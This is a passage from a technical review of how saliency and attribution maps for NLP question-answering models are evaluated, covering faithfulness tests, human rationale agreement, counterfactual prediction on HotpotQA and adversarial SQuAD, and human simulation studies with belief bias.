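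The result did not hold for short film reviews, where random scores had higher comprehensiveness than gradient saliency and IG for both models. Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the words. They cannot tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order, but either explanation counts against maps that highlight only a few words.

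Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much a map's measured faithfulness depends on how the tester removes words. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four classification tasks, none of them question answering. For each example, they kept the map's top 20 percent of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label. They compared the kept tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of those random sets that the kept tokens beat at preserving the model's prediction.

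For Llama-3.2 on a sentence-pair task, maps made from the model's attention had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. The win rate of gradient maps for the same model and task hardly changed, at 83.7 and 83.4 percent. On long film reviews, attention maps did better with replacement (91.8 percent) than with deletion (71.3 percent). Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of the 28 attention results across 55 percent, the minimum win rate that Basu and Chakraborty count as positive evidence.

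They conclude that faithfulness depends on how the tester removes words. A simpler reading is that the measurements are unreliable, since both tests used the same map and the same original calculation by the model. Replacement does not produce normal text either, and in their example it turns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an". A map has stronger support if it does well under both methods, but it may still be faithful if it does well under only one.

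With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 percent, and 14 of these used gradients, which is half of all the gradient results. Many were only slightly below 50 percent, but some were much lower, such as 29.5 percent for GPT-2 on the sentence-pair task. In the bad cases, the gradient often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the text. Prompt wording also had a large effect. In a separate test on the sentence-pair task, GPT-2's gradient maps had a win rate of 14.7 percent with one prompt and 68.6 percent with another, although the model was about as accurate as random guessing with both.

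### Agreement with human rationales

Plausibility needs a separate test. Ramnath and colleagues compared their IG rationales, the words they had removed before each answer became wrong, with human rationales. For 500 SQuAD questions, pairs of annotators marked the passage words they considered most important for reaching the answer, then resolved their disagreements. The annotators were told not to mark only the answer.

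Precision and recall here treat the human rationale as the gold answer, and ignore very common words such as "the".

| | Precision with answer (%) | Recall with answer (%) | Precision without answer (%) | Recall without answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| DCN | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |
| QANet | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

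Most of the agreement came from the answer itself. For example, one passage described Marie Curie as the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, and the question asked what she was the first female recipient of. BERT's rationale was just "Nobel Prize", while the human rationale also included her name and "first female recipient". A map that highlights only the answer doesn't show why the model chose it.

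The low recall does not show that BERT ignored the other words. The procedure stops as soon as the answer becomes wrong, and deleting "Nobel Prize" is enough to make it wrong. The rationale omits any words further down the list, however much the model relied on them, whereas a person marks every word that seems relevant. The two rationales would therefore differ in length even if BERT used the passage exactly as a person does.

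High agreement would not show that a map is faithful either, because people mark the words they would use themselves. In the passage where an added sentence misleads a model into answering "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway", a faithful map should highlight words in the added sentence, but a person would mark the sentence about Elway. The faithful map would get a low agreement score, while a map that highlighted the sentence about Elway could get a perfect score despite hiding the model's mistake. Comparison with human rationales is least reliable when the model and the person use different evidence, as happens with adversarial passages.

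*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that researchers should test faithfulness without considering how plausible an explanation seems to people. It also proposes treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so an imperfect map can still be useful, for instance if it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *QUACKIE* (2020) adds that many papers had judged faithfulness by plausibility, often without acknowledging it. It offers a question answering benchmark whose correct explanations do not come from human annotators.

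Faithfulness and agreement with human rationales sometimes go together. In Zaman and Belinkov's tests, taking the norm instead of the average raised the agreement of gradient times input with human highlights from 0.40 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also made the scores more consistent across languages. But Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between win rates and overlap with human rationales in three language models. They had about 400 examples per model, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 or more about 80 percent of the time, so a weaker correlation is still possible.

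## Predicting failures with a rule applied to the attributions

A saliency map can do well on deletion tests and still not help anyone predict how the model will answer a changed passage. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), Ye, Nair and Durrett tested directly whether maps help with such predictions, using a fixed rule instead of a human reader to turn each map into a prediction.

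1. State a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer, for example that it compares two particular words in the passage.
2. Write realistic changed versions of the passage that test the hypothesis, run the model on them, and record whether its answer changes.
3. Return to the original passage and add up the attributions of the words that the hypothesis concerns.
4. Compare the total with a threshold. In this example, a total above the threshold means predicting that the answer will change when those words change.

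This is counterfactual prediction, because the rule, unlike Mudrakarta and colleagues', uses only the map of the original passage.

### Two documentaries

The clearest example comes from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question is whether two films are both documentaries, and a RoBERTa model correctly answers "yes". IG gives high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, where a person would look. DiffMask, a method that learns which words it can hide without changing the model's output, does the same. A reader of either map would conclude that the model had compared the two descriptions.

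Ye, Nair and Durrett replaced the first "documentary" with "romance", then the second, then both. The right answer was now "no" in all three cases, but the model answered "yes" every time. (They concede that a romance about smoking is an unlikely film.)

The IG map was plausible but led to the wrong prediction. It may still have been accurate for the comparison IG makes, which is between "documentary" and an uninformative reference input. The experiment compared "documentary" with "romance" instead. If the model's answer depends on having a genre word in that position but not on which one, "documentary" can get a high score even though replacing it with another genre word would not change the answer.

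A third map scored pairs of words. It looked less sensible, because it gave little weight to any pair that included "documentary", but it led to the right prediction.

### Attributions for pairs of words

Single words can get the same scores whether or not the model matches the question to the passage, as the earlier example of matched words showed. Pairwise attributions are meant to show which words the model connected.

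The third map starts from attention, which models such as BERT and RoBERTa use to pass information between tokens. In each layer, every token receives a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and the weight $A_{ij}$ is the share that token $i$ receives from token $j$. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads.

A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect on the answer. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Self-Attention Attribution*, where BERT correctly judged that two sentences contradict each other. Some of the largest weights were on links to the marker that separates the sentences, but these links contributed little to the judgement. The link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other contributed most.

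To measure such contributions, they applied IG to the attention weights instead of the embeddings:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the output to explain, and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The path runs from $\alpha = 0$, where no token takes in anything, to the actual weights at $\alpha = 1$. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 points. Suppose one link has a weight of 0.6 and an average gradient of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and an average gradient of 2. Their attributions are 0.06 and 0.4, so the link with the smaller weight contributes more.

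Ye, Nair and Durrett saw a problem with scaling the weights of all layers at once. The weights in a higher layer normally depend on what the lower layers pass up, so forcing them to fixed values can distort the gradients for the lower layers. Their layer-wise version scales one layer at a time:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_\ell) = A_\ell \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F_\ell(\alpha A_\ell)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $A_\ell$ contains the weights of layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the output when only these weights are scaled and the model computes every other layer as usual. The score for a pair of tokens is the sum of its attributions over all heads and layers.

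Within each layer, the attributions satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output minus what the output would be if that layer's attention were zero. Their sum over all layers can't be interpreted this way, because several layers can each get credit for the same effect.

### Changed facts and added sentences in HotpotQA

Ye, Nair and Durrett wrote changed passages for 50 yes/no questions like the one about documentaries. One question is whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany, and in the passage one is German and the other French. Describing each man as either German or French gives four versions of the passage, including the original. The model changed its answer at least once for 52 percent of the questions. The rule adds up the attributions of the two nationality words and predicts a change if the total is high.

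The researchers also used 50 bridge questions, which require using one fact to find another. One asks what government position a woman held and identifies her only through another clause. The model correctly answered "United States Ambassador", but the map showed that it relied mainly on the words "what government position". When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to "United States secretary".

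They wrote two such sentences for each bridge question, and for 56 percent of the questions, at least one of the two changed the model's answer. The rule uses the share of the question's attribution that falls on its main part, such as "What government position is held by the woman". A high share suggests that the model is ignoring the clause that identifies the woman, so the rule predicts that an added sentence will mislead the model.

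### Adversarial SQuAD

The third test used Jia and Liang's AddSent passages and a RoBERTa model that scored 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 68.0 under attack. The researchers kept the 276 questions that had at least four valid distractor sentences, which gave 1,506 inputs including the original passages. The model counted as resisting the attack only if it gave the same answer to every version.

The rule adds up the attributions of the proper nouns and numbers in the question. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". AddSent replaces such words when it writes a distractor, so a model that relies on them should be harder to mislead. The rule therefore predicts that the model will keep its answer when the total is high. In one failure, a distractor changed the model's answer, and the layer-wise map showed that the model had relied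 on "what typeface" and ignored "ABC".

The researchers compared seven attribution methods with two simpler ways of predicting the outcome: always guessing the more common one, and applying a threshold to the model's confidence in its original answer. SHAP works like LIME but weights the altered texts differently. Archipelago scores pairs of words by hiding almost everything else.

The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets. AUC is the probability that the score correctly orders two randomly chosen questions, one where the answer changed and one where it did not. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

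| | HotpotQA yes/no (%) | HotpotQA bridge (%) | Adversarial SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| IG | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| DiffMask | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
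| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

On the adversarial passages, IG was only 3.3 points more accurate than the model's confidence, or nine more correct predictions out of 276. LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients, did better. The layer-wise method had the highest accuracy in all three tests, but on SQuAD it was nearly tied with the original attention attribution.

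### Thresholds fitted to the test questions

These accuracies are somewhat too high because Ye, Nair and Durrett chose the best threshold for each method using the same questions they tested it on. This matters a good deal with only 50 yes/no questions. The model changed its answer on 26 of them and kept it on 24. If a score ranked these questions in random order, the best threshold would still be right for 58 percent of them on average, and for at least 64 percent about one time in seven. This may explain why model confidence had an accuracy of 64 percent on these questions even though its AUC was 49.8, no better than guessing.

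Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the cutoff for a screening test. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by drawing samples of different sizes from the records of 44,503 people. Choosing a cutoff and measuring its accuracy on the same sample made the questionnaire seem better at detecting depression than it was, especially in smaller samples.

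With 276 questions, a score with no predictive value would beat the majority guess by only about 2 points on average, so a lucky threshold is unlikely to explain IG's result on SQuAD. IG also has some predictive value in all three tests when measured by AUC, which needs no threshold. The differences between methods on HotpotQA are less certain. The layer-wise method got six more yes/no questions right than IG and three more bridge questions, and the difference on bridge questions was not statistically significant.

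The SQuAD rule also lacks a useful control, such as a count of the names and numbers in each question. The rule adds up scores, so a question with many names and numbers will tend to get a higher total than a question with one. The count alone might have predicted some of the same outcomes.

Ye and Durrett (2021) addressed both problems in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* They trained a classifier on 500 adversarial SQuAD examples to predict whether RoBERTa's answer was correct, then tested it on the remaining examples. Its inputs included the total attribution for each part of speech in the question and the passage. The classifier was right 70.3 percent of the time with LIME attributions, compared with 63.6 percent when it had the same information about the words but no attributions.

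So attributions can help on questions that were not used to fit the rule. But this task was easier, because the classifier used a map of the attacked passage itself. Ye and Durrett also did not test IG, because they assumed users would not have access to the model's internal calculations.

The classifier learned patterns specific to AddSent. Attributions improved its accuracy by only about 1 point on HotpotQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from the web. A classifier trained on either of these datasets did not transfer to adversarial SQuAD, and one trained on adversarial SQuAD did not transfer to them. For developers who can retrain the model, 500 labelled attacks are also more useful for that than for training a classifier, since training RoBERTa on them raised its F1 under attack from 68.0 to 84.3.

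### How much the pairs contribute

Ye, Nair and Durrett conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than scores for single words. Their rule is a weak test of this, because it adds up the scores of every pair that includes a relevant word, whether the model linked "Florida" in the question to "Florida" in the passage or to something else. The rule therefore discards much of the layer-wise method's information about pairs, yet that method still did better. Archipelago also scores pairs, and it did worse than IG in all three tests. The results support one attention-based method more than pairwise attributions in general.

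Later comparisons are also mixed. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested BERT and a similar model, BART, on sentence pairs and fact-checking. When they removed the words in the highest-scoring pairs, layer-wise attention attribution mostly did worse than a random choice of words. In nine of twelve comparisons, a second model predicted the first model's answers better with links between whole phrases than with single words or word pairs. These links improved its F1 score by up to 7.9 points over no explanation.

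For generative models, *SPEX* (2025) scores combinations of input parts. In a removal test with Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, it identified influential text better than single-part scores did. This is evidence that the scores are faithful to the model, but not that they would predict its answer to a rewritten passage.

### Paragraph order

Some failures depend on where words appear in the passage. When Ye, Nair and Durrett changed the order of the paragraphs in HotpotQA passages, the model often changed its answer. They suspect that it had learned to favour the first paragraph, where the answer tends to be. None of their maps could reveal this, because each map scores words or pairs of words and has no separate score for position that the rule could add up.

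Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *Revisiting LRP*. Their version of layer-wise relevance propagation divides the credit for each token between its content and its position. In tests that masked parts of the input to LLaMA 3 8B, the position scores alone did about as well as an existing method that ignored position. Bakish and colleagues did not test whether these scores predict the effect of reordering paragraphs.

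Position can also affect the maps themselves. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tested four highlighting methods on five models, using cases where the researchers knew which text the model had relied on. All four methods did worse on long texts and were biased by position when the input contained two texts. When a rule compares an original passage with an added sentence, this bias could look like a difference in how the model uses them.

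### From a rule to a reader

Even a rule that works well may be hard for a person to discover. Ye, Nair and Durrett chose to add up the attributions on names and numbers because they knew how AddSent constructs its distractors. Someone looking at a coloured passage would have to think of the same rule, estimate the total by eye, and choose a threshold without knowing the outcomes.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of gap by giving crowdworkers and a trained program the same explanations and asking both whether a model's output would rise if one input feature increased. With LIME, the program was right 92.9 percent of the time after four training examples and 99.7 percent after 1,000. Crowdworkers with LIME were right 69.4 percent of the time after 15 practice questions with feedback, compared with 48.6 percent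 for a group without explanations. LIME was the most useful explanation for both the program and the people, but some crowdworkers never worked out how to use it.

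## People predicting a model's answers on adversarial passages

A person who predicts a model's answers has their own view of the correct answer, unlike a fixed rule. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, ran the main human experiment on how that view affects the predictions. They showed crowdworkers gradient saliency maps or integrated gradients (IG) maps and asked them to predict a model's answers on ordinary and adversarial passages.

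### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes it rather than by its logic. González and colleagues illustrate it with two arguments from psychology. In the first, all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. The second is the same argument about cats. Both are logically valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but people call the argument about birds invalid more often. González and colleagues attribute this to a less believable premise. But both arguments include the false premise that no animals can fly, so the difference more likely comes from the conclusion, which people know is false for birds and true for cats.

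In a prediction experiment, participants show belief bias when they guess the correct answer instead of the model's. This earns high scores on questions the model usually gets right, so an experiment that uses only those questions could rank two explanation methods wrongly.

Crowdworkers may be especially prone to this bias. González and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on prior beliefs when they were short of time, and when the material was neutral rather than threatening or offensive. Crowdworkers earn more per hour by working fast, and SQuAD passages tend to be neutral because they come from Wikipedia.

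Two of the three researchers had earlier tested LIME on five language tasks without telling participants what the task was, so that they could not rely on their own idea of the right output (Gonzalez and Søgaard, 2020, *The Reverse Turing Test for Evaluating Interpretability Methods on Unknown Tasks*). This is hard to do in question answering, because the question reveals the task. González and colleagues also suggest using passages about fictional worlds. That would remove beliefs about facts, but readers could still find the correct answer in the passage. For their own experiment, they used one model that is nearly always wrong, and passages that make a good model wrong more often.

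### Two models and 123 crowdworkers

The strong model was a BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, with an F1 of 0.79 on ordinary passages and 0.66 on Jia and Liang's adversarial ones. The second model was a BERT trained to take the last word of the question and answer with its first occurrence in the passage. A few lines of code could have applied this rule perfectly, but they would have had no gradients for a saliency map. The trained model's F1 was about 0.90 when scored against the rule's answers. Scored against the correct answers, it was only 0.17 on ordinary passages and 0.15 on adversarial ones, because the rule is rarely right. For example, when a question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the passage gives the 9th century, but the rule gives "recorded".

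Each map highlighted the ten tokens with the highest attributions for the start of the model's answer and the ten with the highest for its end. The two sets often overlapped. González and colleagues do not give the reference input or the number of points for IG, or say how they reduced each token's gradient to one score. These choices can change a map substantially, so the results apply to one version of each method.

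The task was forward prediction with feedback.

1. The participant reads a question and a passage, with or without a map.
2. The participant clicks on the first and last tokens of the shortest span that matches what the model probably answered.
3. The interface locks this guess and shows the model's actual answer, and then the next question appears.

The study had twelve groups of participants, one for each combination of model, type of passage and type of map (none, IG or gradients). All groups worked on the same 120 questions, with at least three people per question. The 123 crowdworkers, only about ten per group, made 35 guesses each, or about 4,300 in total. The researchers judged by hand whether each guess matched the model's answer, because people often chose a slightly longer or shorter span. They treated each person's first 15 guesses as practice and left them out of the main results.

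| Share of guesses that matched the model's answer | No explanation | IG | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, ordinary passages | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Strong model, adversarial passages | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Rule-following model, ordinary passages | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Rule-following model, adversarial passages | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

In every row, scores were higher with either map than without one. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between gradients (0.49) and no map (0.38) on the strong model's adversarial passages.

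The maps made the biggest difference with the rule-following model. People without a map did not work out the rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every guess. On ordinary passages, they kept giving the correct answer 48% of the time, although the model almost never did. People shown gradients did so 6% of the time. Anyone who had discovered the rule would have matched the model on about nine guesses in ten. People with maps matched it less often, so many of them had not fully worked out the rule.

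The gain from maps on the strong model's ordinary passages is less impressive than it looks. A person who always gave the correct answer would have scored about 0.79, the same as the group with gradients and slightly below the group with IG. The group without maps scored only 0.45 because they gave the correct answer just 46 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the group with IG, on text where Jia and Liang's participants had an F1 of 92.6. González and colleagues suspect that once people had seen the model make a few mistakes, they expected more without knowing when they would occur. The maps may have helped largely by stopping this second-guessing.

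González and colleagues base their main conclusion on which method did better for each model. IG did better for the strong model, and gradients did better for the rule-following one, by as much as 0.11. An experiment with only a strong model and ordinary passages would have favoured IG, and they argue that belief bias makes such a result misleading.

### What happened when the strong model was wrong

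On the strong model's adversarial passages, the IG and gradient groups had almost equal scores, at 0.52 and 0.49. But they guessed quite differently, judging by how often each group's guesses matched the gold answer.

| Strong model, adversarial passages | Matched the model's answer | Matched the gold answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| IG | 0.52 | 0.35 | +0.17 |
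| Gradients | 0.49 | 0.60 | −0.11 |

When the model is right, its answer is the gold answer, so a guess matches both or neither. These guesses cancel out in the last column, so only the passages the model got wrong affect it. A positive number means that, on those passages, people guessed the model's wrong answer more often than the correct one.

The model's F1 of 0.66 implies that it was wrong on roughly a third of these passages. For IG, at least 0.17 of all guesses must have matched a wrong answer, so people with IG maps foresaw at least half of the mistakes. The same arithmetic gives at most about a third for people with gradients, and about the same for people without maps. But the group with IG did poorly when the model was right. At most 0.35 of their guesses can have matched a correct answer from the model, out of a possible 0.66. (These figures are approximate, because F1 also gives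 credit for partly correct answers.)

González and colleagues conclude that people with gradients were relying on their prior beliefs, and that this condition was considerably harder for people with IG. The second conclusion fits badly with the time people took, which was 18.9 seconds per question with IG, 48.4 with gradients and 36.1 without a map. People with IG may have picked highlighted words without reading much of the passage, which would also explain why they foresaw more of the model's mistakes and missed more of its correct answers. According to research that González and colleagues cite, answering quickly should also have increased belief bias, yet the fastest group gave the correct answer least often.

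Someone who ignored the map and always predicted the correct answer would have scored about 0.66 on these passages, well above either group. The strong model still answered most of them correctly, and its F1 fell by only 0.13 when the distractors were added, so the passages are a weak test of whether people can foresee an adversarial failure. The model was already wrong on about a fifth of the ordinary passages, so the distractors probably account for less than half of its mistakes on the adversarial ones.

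Excluding practice guesses, each group made about 200 guesses, of which only about 27 would have been on passages where the distractor changed a right answer to a wrong one. González and colleagues do not report separate results for those passages, or how many guesses fell inside the distractor sentence. Either would have been more informative than the overall average.

### The first 15 guesses

Leaving out practice guesses is common, but here that choice determines which method performs best. An appendix to the paper gives the results for all 35 guesses.

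| Share of all guesses that matched the model's answer | No explanation | IG | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, ordinary passages | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Strong model, adversarial passages | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Rule-following model, ordinary passages | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Rule-following model, adversarial passages | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Gradients now beat IG in all four rows. On the strong model's adversarial passages, gradients are now significantly better than no explanation and IG is not, the reverse of the earlier result. The sign that people with IG foresaw the model's mistakes also disappears, because their guesses matched the gold answer 47% of the time, almost exactly as often as they matched the model's answer.

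This undermines the main conclusion of the prediction experiment. If the order of the methods is the same for both models and both types of passage, adding a bad model and adversarial passages did not change it. The change that González and colleagues report appears only after they remove 43 percent of the data.

They chose the cut-off because accuracy with both kinds of map seemed to rise after about 15 examples. Choosing it from the results carries the same risk as fitting a threshold to the test questions. Accuracy also didn't rise in every case. If everyone made 35 guesses, the two tables imply that average accuracy over the first 15 on the strong model's adversarial passages was about 0.38 with IG and 0.68 with gradients. It then rose to 0.52 with IG but fell to 0.49 with gradients.

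For the rule-following model, the implied score with integrated gradients (IG) is close to zero for early guesses and about 0.6 for later ones. It would be odd for people with maps to start out below people without them and then improve so abruptly. Part of the reason may be that the early and late guesses covered different sets of questions, since González and colleagues handed the questions out in small fixed batches.

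On the strong model's ordinary passages, the group without maps also changed, giving the correct answer about 74 percent of the time at the start and 46 percent at the end. This supports the idea that seeing the model's mistakes led them to second-guess it. Because of the drop, removing the early guesses lowered the score without a map from 0.53 to 0.45, which made the maps look more helpful by comparison.

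González and colleagues acknowledge that IG seemed to require longer training, and they suggest that its maps confused people by highlighting irrelevant words. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length affects how important it looks, and that people's reading of saliency maps changes as they see more of them, which also suggests that practice matters. So there may be no single right cut-off between early and later guesses, because the early ones are closer to those of someone who sees a map occasionally, and the later ones to those of someone who works with maps every day.

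The difference of 0.03 between IG and gradients in the later guesses is too small to support a ranking. With about 200 guesses per group, the margin of error on such a difference would be about 0.10 even if every guess were independent. But each group had only about ten people, who each made many guesses, so one or two unusual participants could shift a whole group's result. The researchers' significance tests compared averages per question, which does not account for many guesses coming from the same person.

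### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed people maps from two models side by side, for the same question and passage, and asked which model was likely to perform better in general use. They added a third, medium model, TinyBERT, which is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. Its F1 was about 0.20 below the strong model's. They collected 1,440 choices from 48 crowdworkers, again using 120 questions.

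| Share of choices that picked the strong model | Gradients | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model against rule-following model | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Strong model against medium model | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The difference between methods is significant in the second row but not in the first, and 0.52 is barely above chance. González and colleagues found this surprising, given how much the two models differ. They argue that belief bias is enough to reject a model that answers "recorded" to a question about a date, but that choosing between two fairly sensible models takes more careful analysis.

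A rough calculation makes the IG result less surprising and the gradient result more surprising. Suppose a person could tell from the highlighting what each model had answered, chose the model with the correct answer, and guessed at random when both were right or both were wrong. That person would pick the better model with probability 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy. A difference of 0.20 gives 0.60, and the difference of 0.62 between the strong and rule-following models gives 0.81. IG's 0.52 is only a little below 0.60, whereas the 0.85 for gradients is far above it.

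People must therefore have noticed something in the gradient maps besides the answers that led them to choose the strong model on question after question. Better models may have neater gradient maps, but the comparison involved only one medium model, which has six layers where BERT has twelve, so the maps may have differed for reasons unrelated to quality. If people happened to like the look of one model's maps, they would have chosen that model almost every time. Telling these explanations apart would require several medium models of different designs.

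After each choice, participants described how the worse model would fail, and the researchers sorted these comments into categories. In the comparison with the medium model, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments on IG maps and about 15 percent of those on gradient maps. One person wrote that a model "seems confused about what it's looking for" because it highlighted all sorts of things in the question. Another objected that the map highlighted neither key word in a question about the year Lavoisier's work was published.

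These complaints are about plausibility. People would make the same complaints about a faithful map of a model that ignores a name, as DrQA seems to have ignored "Broncos". González and colleagues leave open whether the IG maps were more faithful, and whether engineers who know how neural networks work could have used them better.

### A map of the answer being guessed

The most serious doubt about the prediction experiment is that the maps may have revealed the answers people had to guess. Each map explained the model's choice of where that answer starts and ends. If the highest attributions fall on the answer itself, a person can identify it from the map without learning why the model chose it.

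IG tends to highlight the answer. In the human rationale study of SQuAD models, most of the agreement between people and IG came from the answer words. An earlier paper by the same team, *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020), looked at the five passage words with the highest IG scores. With scores calculated at BERT's first layer, 27 percent of these words were part of the answer, and at the last layer 35 percent were. A three-word answer makes up 2 percent of a 150-word passage, so answer words are heavily over-represented among the top five.

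Participants in the model-selection experiment also treated the highlighted words as the model's answer. Some explained that a model was worse because it had not highlighted the right answer, or because the answer had to be a name and none of the highlighted words could be one.

Hase and Bansal propose a protocol that withholds the explanation during the test. In reply, González and colleagues concede that a map can in theory simply mark the answer span, but say that an experimenter can easily control how much the map shows, which is why they highlighted only the top ten tokens. This reply is not convincing, because the limit removes highlighting only from lower-scoring words. If the answer is among the top ten tokens, it stays highlighted, with fewer other highlights to distract the reader.

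Their other arguments for showing the map are stronger. They doubt that people can learn how a model behaves from the few examples an experiment has time for, unless the model is so good that it is easy to predict. People who cannot learn this will rely on their prior beliefs instead (belief bias). Training people with maps and testing them without maps also makes the test unlike the training. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a third option, counterfactual prediction, with language models as the predictors.

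To avoid revealing the model's output, the researchers in the earlier work on LIME removed its decision and probabilities from the display and turned the colours grey, so that the shading showed only how important each word was (González, 2021, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing*, doctoral thesis). This works when the output is a label such as "positive", but in span selection the output is a place in the text, so grey shading there reveals it just as well as coloured shading would.

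The maps cannot have revealed the model's answer every time, because people would then have scored close to 1 in every condition. On adversarial passages, they may have highlighted both the real answer and the fake one, so people had to choose between them. Even then, narrowing the choice to two places would help people guess the model's answer far more than it would help them understand the model.

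Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a way to measure this effect for written explanations. They first check whether a predictor can name the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate how much the explanation improves predictions in each group and average the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \mathrm{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\right).$$

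Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 maps leak the answer and improve predictions by 40 points, while the other 20 don't help at all. The ordinary average gain is 32 points, and the adjusted score is 20. The zero gain from the maps that don't leak is the most useful number, because it means the maps helped only by giving away the answer. Hase and colleagues stress that leaking does not make an explanation bad, and most explanations written by people leak too. But leaking does make correct predictions poor evidence of understanding.

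Applying this method to saliency maps would require a group of participants who see only the highlighted words of the passage. González and colleagues had no such group, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from leaking.

### Random highlights

The experiment also lacked a group that saw random highlights. Any highlighting may change how people work, for instance by making them take the task more seriously or discouraging them from just giving the correct answer. Comparing the maps with no map can't separate these effects from whatever people learned from the attributions.

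Evidence from image models suggests that meaningless highlighting by itself has little effect on how well people predict a model's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 participants, included a control group shown an uninformative map. In one task, where the model had to tell huskies from wolves, people shown these maps predicted its answers correctly 53 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 66 percent for people shown no map.

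For text, *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods with random scores, using 100 film reviews and 100 news articles that BERT had classified correctly. Crowdworkers saw only the 5 to 40 highest-scoring words, while dots replaced the rest, and had to choose the label or answer "I don't know". The overall score is average accuracy, with more weight on versions that show fewer words, because they are harder.

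| Score (%) | Random words | Gradients | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 42.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| News articles | 64.1 | 72.9 | 82.0 |

Both kinds of map were clearly better than random, so the words they select carry information people can use. This makes it unlikely that the large gains in the 2021 experiment came merely from having something highlighted. But Lu and colleagues hid everything else, so their study comes close to measuring leaking directly. It shows that people can often work out the label from the highlighted words alone.

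IG also did better than gradients here, the reverse of their order in the full data from 2021. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other. A film review often contains several words that each suggest the label, whereas an answer span is in one place.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 news articles that BERT had misclassified. People identified the correct topic of 50 articles from the top five IG words, compared with 29 from the gradient words and 15 from random words. The researchers see this as evidence in favour of IG. But it could mean that IG is worse for predicting the model's answers, since the model did not choose the correct topic. This depends on whether the maps explained the model's label or the correct one, which Lu and colleagues do not specify.

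### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later study, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), also used BERT, SQuAD and IG. It averaged the attributions for the start and end of the model's answer and highlighted the top 15 words. It included a group with no map and, unlike González and colleagues' study, a group that saw only the answer highlighted.

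The task was different because everyone saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

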